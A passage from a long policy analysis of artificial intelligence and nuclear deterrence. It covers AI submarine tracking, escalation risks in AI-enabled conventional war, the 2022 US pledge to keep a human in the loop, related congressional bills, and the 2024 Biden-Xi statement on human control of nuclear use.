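Submarines are harder to track than trucks. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that found a submarine would struggle to report it. A small drone also has little power for its sensors and propulsion, and it must stay quiet to avoid detection. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve too. Knowing that a submarine was in a chokepoint one day is also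 of little use for a strike a month later.

The works Horowitz cites on submarine tracking date from 2016 to 2019. AI has since become much better at research and may help engineers design the missing batteries and sensors. Someone would still have to build enormous numbers of sensors and put them in the sea, which would probably take years, and rivals might notice.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence soon. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025, Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and questioned whether the president would accept this. Her doubt is reasonable because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike. A test against American launchers standing in for Chinese ones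 would not show how many Chinese decoys the system had mistaken for real launchers.

Winter-Levy argued that once countries have nuclear weapons, the "balance of nerves" decides their contests more than the balance of power does. A country with much better AI could still lose a dispute if its rival cared more and was willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war. That holds only as long as the stronger country expects to suffer retaliation. Lalwani acknowledged that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation by giving one country new ways to find weapons before its rivals had time to develop new ways to hide them.

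The world could become more dangerous even if deterrence survives. Rodriguez's interview summary lists arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times among the possible effects. An attacker needs to be nearly certain of success before it will try a disarming strike, but a little doubt about whether its forces would survive is enough to make a defender change its plans. If a strike had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 Chinese launchers, an American planner would see a 99.4% chance that at least one would survive to retaliate, while a Chinese planner would expect to lose 95 of them.

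The defender could respond fairly safely by building more submarines or better decoys. It could also respond more dangerously, by giving field commanders authority to launch or by planning to launch on warning. A government under time pressure may choose these riskier measures because it can change orders much faster than it can build submarines.

Horowitz ties stability to each government's confidence in its second strike, as well as to what the technology can do. People tend to overrate new technology, so a tracking system that does not work could still provoke a rival who believes it works. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability.

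### Conventional war that reaches nuclear systems

Chinese writers also worry about conventional weapons. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, who wrote in 2018 that long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Other Chinese experts have warned that drone swarms could threaten China's nuclear facilities. These scholars and commentators do not have the authority to order a launch, and their warnings also help to justify a buildup. Still, some Chinese specialists already connect AI in conventional weapons with the survival of nuclear forces.

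Entanglement could turn a conventional attack into a nuclear crisis without either side intending it. Suppose that, during a war over Taiwan, American software recommends striking a communications center because the center directs China's conventional missiles. The center also carries orders to nuclear units, so the strike cuts off part of China's nuclear command. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether Washington knew the center also served nuclear units. They send nuclear launchers out of their bases and let local commanders fire if they lose contact with Beijing. American satellites detect the launchers moving, and Washington has to consider whether China is about to attack.

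Satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles, so an enemy has a reason to blind them in a conventional war. The victim would then lose some of its nuclear warning during a crisis.

Horowitz and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately but doesn't know it is crossing an adversary's red line. In accidental escalation, the act itself is unintended, as when a weapon malfunctions or leaders lose control of a subordinate. AI could contribute to both. Software might select the communications center as a target because it lacks information about the center's nuclear role, or an armed drone might attack the wrong ship.

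Speed makes both kinds harder to stop. Militaries want AI partly to act before an opponent can respond. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described this as operating at "machine speed." Horowitz and colleagues explain the danger through tight coupling, in which one action directly causes another and leaves people little time to notice or intervene. If an automated attack triggers an automated defense, which triggers another attack, commanders may learn of the exchange only after several rounds.

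Even if people approve every target, there can be too many for them to review carefully. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, if 1% of the targets in a war with China also served nuclear forces, about ten of those would be struck in a day. Software could flag these sites and refer them to a senior officer, but it would need data identifying them, which governments keep secret.

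Fast conventional war can also change nuclear policy before any dual-use system is hit. A government may fear losing so quickly that it will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, this fear could push it toward launching on warning or delegating authority in advance. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, create the same pressure. AI adds the risk that hurried leaders will leave the judgment to an algorithm they trust too much. According to the 2019 paper, a country facing an enemy with much better conventional automation may also rely more heavily on nuclear weapons to compensate.

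The danger may be smaller than this implies. Governments with nuclear weapons already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. Horowitz and colleagues note that military accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have never been known to start a war. Horowitz concedes, however, that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional conflict. History is also a poor guide, because no two nuclear powers have fought a large conventional war against each other.

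A government can reduce the danger by giving nuclear forces their own satellites and communications. That costs money, and a government may prefer some overlap between nuclear and conventional systems if it makes an enemy hesitate to attack the conventional ones.

### Eight recommendations

The CNAS report makes four types of recommendations. The last column discusses whether an outsider could tell if the US government had carried each one out.

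| Type | Recommendation | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Build knowledge about AI and nuclear weapons | Hardly, without a measure of knowledge |
| Safeguards | Set policy and technical criteria for when and how to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes | Yes, if the government publishes them |
| Safeguards | Include AI in oversight and reviews of the American arsenal | Yes, from the published parts of a review |
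| Investment | Fund AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that improve defense and resilience | Partly, from budgets |
| Diplomacy | Include AI in talks on nuclear and other strategic risks, and those risks in talks on AI | Partly, from agendas |
| Diplomacy | Promote norms for the safe use of AI with nuclear and other strategic weapons | Partly, since declarations are public but practice is often secret |
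| Diplomacy | Consult allies about AI and extended deterrence, the American promise to protect them | Partly, since meetings are easy to count but hard to judge |
| Diplomacy | Pursue risk reduction and crisis management with China and Russia | Yes for a particular agreement, but not for a "comprehensive set" |

The two safeguards are the easiest to check, because it will be clear whether officials have written the criteria and the review. The executive summary assigns no agency, deadline or budget to any of the eight. The Federation of American Scientists proposal for risk assessments is narrower, but it names the offices that should do the work, so Congress would know whom to ask about delays. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), the press release for the report, urges policymakers to address these issues before the technology is widely used, so the lack of dates is also a weakness.

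The proposed criteria for human involvement would apply to all nuclear-related processes, not only launch orders, so they could require an analyst to confirm each sighting of a mobile launcher. Such checks would reduce mistakes but would not reassure the country that owned the launcher.

Investment in space and cyber systems raises a different problem, because some defensive tools can also be used to attack. Software that finds weaknesses in American networks could find them in Chinese networks too, and a satellite that can approach another to inspect it might be able to disable it. Beijing would have trouble telling a defensive program from preparations for an attack. Spare satellites and separate communications are probably safer purchases than such tools. A country with spare satellites and well-defended networks can lose some of them without panicking, and an enemy gains less by attacking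 them.

Horowitz proposes a more specific diplomatic measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Governments would share information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning, so that a collision or a stray drone would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. Outsiders could check whether the governments had signed the agreement and were meeting. It would do little about the hunt for submarines, because a navy that can follow an enemy submarine has a strong reason to keep that ability secret.

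## The American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop

Stokes and his co-authors recommended criteria for human involvement that would add detail to a promise the United States had made more than two years earlier. In October 2022 the Biden administration released its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. It committed the country, "in all cases," to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment." Depp and Scharre call this a landmark because no earlier American policy had dealt with AI in nuclear command, but they think it leaves open many questions about implementation.

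Two former officials described the origin of the wording in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. In early 2021, a national commission on AI recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a few months later that the government adopt the idea, and he remembers Pentagon officials finding it odd. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials had bigger concerns. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, said the sentence is in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation.

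### What the wording rules out

The promise rules out software that detects an attack and launches missiles by itself, even if a person could stop the launch. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop only if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would also break the promise, because no person would carry out the response the president had chosen in advance.

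An American copy of Perimeter is a harder case, because officers in a bunker would still fire the rockets. If the president had approved the arrangement beforehand, its defenders could argue that a human was in the loop and that the officers were carrying out a presidential decision. That may be why Depp and Scharre were not certain the promise already forbids dead hands.

The word "executing" in the 2022 sentence also leaves unclear whether a person must approve each target. Vaddi imagined a president approving an option to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hunt for the launchers. Software would then make many smaller decisions. Vaddi stressed that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. McGuire would clearly rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

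McGuire also thinks AI might make many decisions once nuclear weapons are in use, possibly including decisions to use more of them. The American promise applies "in all cases", which leaves little room for this unless "initiate" refers only to the first use in a war.

"Informing" is the broadest word in the promise. A president's information comes from satellites, analysts and staff long before anyone proposes a launch, so the wording covers much more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which McGuire says was the concern. How much more depends on the meaning of "critical," which the review did not define. McGuire also says that people who summarize the policy as "no AI in NC3" are badly wrong, and he is right that the promise allows AI throughout the system.

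### One summary and two officers

An invented case illustrates Depp and Scharre's questions. During a crisis, software examines 4,000 satellite images of a rival's missile bases overnight. It writes a one-page summary, based on 30 of the images, reporting that a dozen mobile launchers have left their bases. A major reads the summary and forwards it, and a general includes it in the president's morning briefing, though neither officer has opened any of the images.

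Depp and Scharre ask whether "critical" actions are only those immediately around the president or also include steps further down the chain. If only the briefing counts, the general's involvement satisfies the promise. A more useful test would be whether a mistake at a given step could change the president's decision. Mistaking a dozen fuel trucks for launchers could easily do so. By that test, identifying the launchers was a critical action, and no person took part in it.

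Depp and Scharre raise the starkest case of a person simply relaying a machine's result, in which someone hands the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch a nuclear attack. The Pentagon's 2012 definition does little to settle whether this is allowed, because it concerns weapons and targets, and a summary has neither. In the invented case, the software's summary could not have reached the president without two people's positive input, so the arrangement meets the usual meaning of "in the loop." But the president would be the first person to judge the evidence, and would probably assume that the officers had already done so.

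**How much of the raw data must people see?** One analyst who spent 20 seconds on each of the 4,000 images would need more than 22 hours. Opening only the 30 images behind the summary, at two minutes each, would take an hour and show whether the launchers were real, but it would not reveal any that the software had missed in the other 3,970.

The analyst could look for missed launchers in a random sample of the remaining 3,970 images. Checking 200 would take a little over an hour. If 40 of the 3,970 contained a missed launcher, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only five did, the chance would be about 23%. Sampling can therefore expose software that often misses launchers, but it can't show that a particular summary is complete.

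Crews have three or four minutes to judge a missile warning, which is too short for any of this checking. A single rule about raw data would be either too lax for a crisis that lasts days or impossible to follow in an attack. For missile warning, people would have to do most of the checking beforehand, by testing the software and learning where it fails.

Depp and Scharre ask whether the person is there only in case the AI malfunctions, or must help analyze the information, develop options and make recommendations. If the major's only job is to catch malfunctions, the evidence on overtrust suggests that the major will miss many of them. Alternatively, the major could study the images and write an assessment before seeing the software's version. The general would then have two opinions formed separately, and any disagreement would show where to look again. This would take hours, which a government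 often has in a slow crisis.

The 2022 wording arguably permits all of these arrangements, from two officers who check nothing to an analyst who redoes the work. Depp and Scharre want the Pentagon to choose among them and write its choices into its system design, doctrine and training.

### Why Depp and Scharre favor a law

A new administration can drop a policy on its own. Depp and Scharre argue that a law would prevent a more risk-tolerant president or Pentagon from abandoning the human role without Congress's approval.

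They see a model in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars," to defend against nuclear missiles. Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defenses. This is stronger than requiring a human in the loop in one respect, because someone has to make a decision, not just press a button or pass on a page. "Appropriate level" is vague, perhaps because interceptors must fire within minutes, but a law about nuclear launches could name the president. Even then, the law could not guarantee that the decision was well informed, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had also made an affirmative decision.

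In April 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control."

Congress first legislated on the subject in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The safeguards also include validating messages from command authorities, which the 2022 promise does not mention. The section also supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks, improve planning and model how warheads work.

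*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, says the section ensures that final authorization stays under human control. This overstates its effect, because the section says only what policy "should" be and prohibits nothing. It also protects human action in carrying out a decision but omits "informing," so the two officers and their summary would not violate it.

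The defense act for fiscal year 2026 did little more. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the legislation would create a steering committee on advanced AI, which would have to consider whether humans could still override AI systems used by military commanders. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the act's main nuclear provisions, which include a permanent requirement to deploy at least 400 land-based missiles and a faster schedule for a new cruise missile, but no rule on AI in nuclear command.

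### The proposals of 2026

Several members of Congress proposed an outright ban in 2026. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for the "execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The secretary of defense could temporarily waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons, but not the nuclear ban. Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide."

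The bill is narrower than that argument because it covers only execution, so it would not stop the use of AI to warn a president that an attack was under way. But it may also be broader, because it uses the broad legal definition of AI that came up in Mineiro's debate with Scharre. The ban might therefore cover older software that composes launch messages after a person has given the order.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a different ban in its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The ban's scope would depend largely on whether using software to inform a decision counts as using it for that decision. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear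 targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in June.

| Text | Force | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Information behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy | Assumes the president decides | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy stated in law | Not covered directly | "Positive human actions" | General call for care |
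| Slotkin bill, March 2026 | Proposed ban | Not covered directly | No AI | Not covered |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Proposed ban | No AI | Not covered directly | Unclear |

The committee's more general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI could also be useful. They would require systems to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, which would give investigators more evidence after a mistake. But the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

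The ban may not survive. Liang describes the House committee's version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version was the one its committee had approved. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text.

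### Does the promise still stand?

The Trump administration has kept the promise in a slightly different form. In May 2026, before a Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty review conference, it published a national report that the Arms Control Association treats as reaffirming the policy. In the report, the administration promises to always keep a person in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. The United States also told the conference that it had held an event to discuss the report.

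The new version leaves out the words "all actions critical to." This could broaden the promise, since officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it less than critical. It could also weaken the promise, because the 2022 wording requires a human for every critical action, while the 2026 wording might require only one person somewhere in the process, such as the major who forwarded the summary. The change may just be an editor's attempt to shorten the sentence. The Pentagon could settle the matter by saying which reading it follows.

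The document that contained the original promise will have no direct successor for now. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Colby praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, which predates the promise. Instead of a formal review, the Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

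Policy on military AI in general is also changing. Liang reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) says it orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

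These changes strengthen Depp and Scharre's case for a law. If vendors must permit every lawful use, their own restrictions no longer provide a safeguard. A statute would make a use unlawful, which a promise in a policy document does not do.

### How far AI has entered nuclear operations

STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making," according to Shanahan. Cotton added that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." Accelerating decisions mostly means getting information and options to leaders sooner, so the command plans to use AI in the area where the 2022 promise is least clear.

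The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a discussion among more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research organizations, held in Washington in February 2026. The specialists took it as given that parts of NC3 already use AI. They thought the risk varied greatly with the task: research and development was among the less risky uses, while support for nuclear decisions could carry extreme risks. Whether AI is already in NC3 depends largely on what counts as AI, as in the disagreement between Mineiro and Shanahan.

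Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They also thought much remained to be done on the American commitment to human control, and noted that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

Their assessment is reassuring about nuclear programs but less so about the information a president might receive. Intelligence analysis and planning are among the main inputs to a nuclear decision. If analysts use AI to study a rival's army, they will probably use the same tools when the rival's missile launchers start to move. Shanahan considers this indirect integration "all but certain" and warns that leaders may not know it has happened. Even the official NC3 systems would be hard to survey, because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them.

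Some analysts want the Pentagon to move faster. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that it should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Staff could do that in peacetime, when they have time to question the results. But the simulated crises described earlier show that a model's choices can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded or whether there is a deadline.

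### Too weak or too strict

One objection to the promise is that it doesn't protect the information on which the decision is based. The science advisers whose discussions led to the NTI (2025) study by Shaw and colleagues worried that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient," because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. In the invented case, the president might order a strike because of a dozen fuel trucks, even with full control of American weapons.

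As a partial remedy, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a language model, has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The one-page summary could carry a line saying that software identified the launchers and that nobody had checked the images. Adding it would take almost no time, and the president and the general would know what to ask. But anyone who rewrote or combined the reports would have to keep the label, and it would become useless if it appeared on everything.

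The opposite objection is that strict rules could keep out software that would make warning safer. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial for detecting attacks. Requiring a person to approve every result can also introduce mistakes. Suppose software detects 99% of real attacks, and the officer who must confirm its alarms wrongly dismisses 2% of the correct ones. The combined system detects about 97% of real attacks.

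That loss is worth accepting only if the officer stops enough false alarms. The students in the 1999 experiment on automation bias rejected only about a third of a computer's wrong recommendations. An officer who did no better would reduce false alarms from 1 watch in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, while one who stopped nine out of ten would reduce them to 1 in 10,000. A rule that requires a human check without making it effective could therefore give up some detection for very little safety.

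Depp and Scharre reply that clear rules would help the Pentagon adopt useful AI sooner, and that it can revise them as the technology changes. This is plausible, because a vague promise can discourage a cautious program manager from buying a good warning tool, while a less cautious one can decide that an officer who only forwards the tool's output is enough human involvement. But their point about revision applies better to guidance than to legislation, which is hard to amend. It would make sense to put the ban on AI launch decisions into law, since almost nobody wants flexibility there, and leave the rules about images and summaries to guidance.

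Such guidance would also have to cover software that is moved to a new use. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and sorting images, and requiring new tests and new approval before a tool is moved to a more sensitive one. The software in the invented case might have begun by counting trucks for a logistics office. Under this rule, somebody would have had to test it on missile launchers, and decide what the major and the general must check, before its summary could go into a president's briefing.

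## The US-China statement of November 2024 on human control

The American promise covers only American weapons, so a rival's launch decisions could still depend on software. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and both governments reported afterward that the two presidents saw a need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at a White House briefing that the United States and China had never made such a statement before.

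### From three allies to Lima

Human control over nuclear use first became an international commitment in July 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review repeated most of that language three months later. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

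A deal with China had seemed close a year before Lima. Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents made no such pledge and agreed only that their officials would hold talks on AI risk and safety. Sullivan later confirmed that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside," but did not say whether they had discussed one.

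Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In July, China suspended separate arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. At a summit in Seoul in September, about 60 governments endorsed a document on military AI that included a call for human control and involvement in nuclear use. China declined to endorse it.

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed since Seoul, and Sullivan said that was a question for the Chinese. China's position may not have changed. The Seoul document was long and covered many military uses of AI, so a government could refuse it without objecting to the nuclear passage. The Lima sentence was short and required much less.

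### The two readouts compared

The US and Chinese governments each published their own readout, or summary, of the meeting between Biden and Xi, who did not sign a joint document. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's English text and the White House's. The table compares the two readouts' passages on AI and nuclear weapons.

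| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks on AI | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
| AI resolutions at the United Nations | Each country co-sponsored the other's | The same |
| AI risks and safety | Need to address risks and improve safety | Absent |
| International cooperation on AI | Need to improve it | Need to enhance it |
| Benefits of AI | "AI for good for all" | "AI for good and for all" |
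| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Presidents "stressed" the same need |
| Military AI in general | Need to weigh the risks and develop it prudently and responsibly | Absent |

Apart from the opening verb, the nuclear sentence is nearly identical in both readouts, so negotiators had probably agreed on its wording in advance. They evidently didn't agree on the sentences around it, since the Chinese readout doesn't mention AI safety or the risks of military AI. Among areas of recent progress, the American readout lists "artificial intelligence-related risks" and the Chinese readout lists just "AI."

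China was not trying to save space, since its readout is much longer than the American one. A more likely reason is that Beijing suspects American talk of security risks is an excuse to restrict Chinese technology. Elsewhere in its readout, it complains about countries that "overstretch the national security concept." If that is the reason, extending the Lima statement to other military uses of AI will be harder than the American version suggests.

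Sullivan also made the statement sound firmer than it was. He told reporters that it would be "stated as an agreement in our readout," but the readout says only that the leaders affirmed a need. The Chinese text uses "agreed" for other subjects, namely keeping up communication and coordinating economic policy. Affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, although a government that later automated its launch decisions would still look bad.

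Neither sentence about nuclear weapons mentions AI, so readers infer the connection from nearby sentences. The omission is useful because the commitment to human control then applies to any kind of automation, including the rule-based software of the 1980s. It also meant that the negotiators did not have to define AI, which has complicated the bills in Congress.

### What the sentence leaves open

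The Lima statement covers "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, while the three-power pledge of 2022 also covered the actions that inform a decision and carry it out. Under the Lima statement, software could detect a launch, classify it as an attack and recommend a response, provided that a person then made the choice. Software could also select the individual targets after that choice.

Early warning and decision support are also where militaries most want to use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two STRATCOM commanders on the value of AI, and neither remark contradicts the Lima statement. In October 2024, a month before Lima, one said that advanced AI and data analytics provide "decision advantage." In March 2026, the next commander said that AI and machine learning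 were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

Like the American promise, the statement does not make clear whether a leader who turns on a dead hand system in advance has kept control of the decision. It also does not specify which human must be in control, so a junior officer in a bunker might satisfy it.

Neither readout provides for verification, which would be difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a program that launches missiles could run on a computer already used for something else. To rule this out, they would need to examine a government's most secret software, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. Governments could still offer weaker evidence by publishing their rules for authorizing a launch, explaining which steps require a person, or letting foreign officers watch an exercise. A government could fake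 all of this, but it would have to keep its doctrine, training and public statements consistent with the lie.

The statement has no legal force either. Neither legislature ratified it, and a new leader can ignore it without formally withdrawing. Biden had two months left in office, and when a reporter asked whether Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had received "no assurances of any kind." Michael Horowitz returned in 2024 to lead Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons but have not yet formally renounced it.

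### What CNAS authors wanted, and how they reacted

CNAS authors had recommended diplomacy of this kind before Lima. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, a July 2023 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene, combined three approaches: restricting China's development of military AI, adopting American safeguards whether or not China reciprocated, and pursuing official and unofficial talks with Beijing. In their January 2024 article, Depp and Scharre argued that nuclear-armed states should agree on human control over nuclear use.

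In the debate at CSIS in January 2025, Scharre called Xi's agreement a "huge diplomatic win." He said the next step was to work out what human control means in practice and turn it into internal guidance on how the military may use AI. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp were describing "modest progress" among nuclear-armed states and calling the statement a "valuable first step." This more cautious tone fits the statement's text better, though it may only reflect the difference between speaking in a debate and answering questions in writing.

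Scharre praises the Lima statement, but he also argues from the Patriot accidents that formal authority is not enough for control. By that standard, the statement protects a leader's formal authority but not the quality of the information the leader relies on. He calls for practical guidance to address this weakness, and without it the statement achieves considerably less.

### Whether CNAS influenced the statement

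Scharre and Depp say only that they had argued for such a step, which is accurate. Showing that their work had influence would require evidence linking it to the negotiations, such as a memo that cites it, a draft that borrows its wording, or testimony from an official who used it.

The available public testimony points to a different source, the national commission on AI. Chris McGuire took up its recommendation for the American promise. The commission's final report in 2021 also urged the government to press China and Russia for similar statements. The commission had therefore recommended the basic plan behind the Lima statement two years before the report by Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Greene, and nearly three years before Depp and Scharre's article. In Lima, Jake Sullivan described the statement as the result of work between the two governments and did not credit any outside group.

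The commission's vice chair, Robert Work, was a former chief executive of CNAS, so the two were not simply rivals. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS in 2007, was deputy secretary of state at the time of the Lima meeting. People like these could easily have passed on ideas without citing a paper. But such connections are common in Washington and show only that influence was possible. The same officials also heard from many other organizations.

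Unofficial dialogues are another possible source. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began bringing American and Chinese specialists together in 2019 to discuss AI and national security. Chinese participants in such meetings can take an idea to their own government, which an American policy paper is much less likely to reach. Brookings has continued to publish on the subject, including *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do next.

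CNAS authors probably helped make the idea familiar among American specialists after the government had adopted it. Their larger contribution may be the practical questions that Depp and Scharre asked about the American promise, because nearly all of them also apply to the Lima statement.

### Does a promise that costs nothing matter?

Critics of the statement most often say that neither government gave anything up. Jake Sullivan nearly conceded this when he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already had human control.

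If nearly every government would sign such a statement, a signature is weak evidence of a government's plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 5% chance of secretly planning to automate its launch decisions. It would sign 95% of the time if it had no such plan, and 80% of the time if it did, since lying is easy. After it signs, the chance that it has a secret plan falls only from 5% to about 4%.

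Under the same assumptions, a refusal is much more informative than a signature and raises the chance that a government has secret plans to about 17%. But that depends on honest governments almost never refusing, and China's record in 2024 suggests that they sometimes do. If half of the honest governments would refuse for unrelated reasons, and 60% of those with secret plans would refuse, a refusal raises the chance only to about 6%. So observers should be cautious about drawing conclusions from either a signature or a refusal.

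Defenders of the statement mostly value it as a first step. Jake Sullivan said that "you need to start somewhere" and warned of the risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. A first agreement on an easy point gives officials a text to return to and some experience negotiating on a subject that China had mostly avoided. Sullivan said that he was not predicting further steps and that China would decide for itself whether to take them.

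A norm is also more useful if governments accept it before they are tempted to break it. An automated response may have looked pointless to Beijing in 2024, but it could become more tempting if Chinese leaders came to fear a strike that would kill them before they could respond. An official who opposed it could then point out that Xi had publicly endorsed human control. This might not stop a frightened leadership, but it would make the decision harder to defend both inside the government and abroad.

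The defense is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject of AI in 2026, and their stated reasons included AI incidents and crisis communications between their militaries. They might have done so without Lima. The evidence would be stronger if negotiators had used the Lima sentence as the basis for a more detailed agreement, such as one on early warning or delegated authority.

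Perry World House thinks governments may find it easier to cooperate on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear or AI issues, despite recent setbacks in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference that May ended without a consensus document. In response to the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements, the institute argues that militaries adopt technology slowly, so an agreement made now would still be relevant for years. It also notes that commercial companies develop much of the technology, so some standards and testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to those without revealing a classified program.

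The two governments could therefore build on the Lima statement by agreeing on how to test any AI system that contributes to a nuclear warning, even if neither would let the other see its system. Both militaries would then have the same definition of an adequate test, though the agreement would not prove that either had run the tests.

### The Trump-Xi summits of 2026

Two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, wrote to Trump on 15 September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. They asked Trump to secure Xi's commitment that humans would remain in control of nuclear launch decisions, as The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports. They said American policy already required that AI not weaken nuclear safeguards or remove people from decisions on nuclear use, and they wanted China to follow the same principle. Xi had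 endorsed part of this in Lima, but the lawmakers apparently did not regard that statement as enough.

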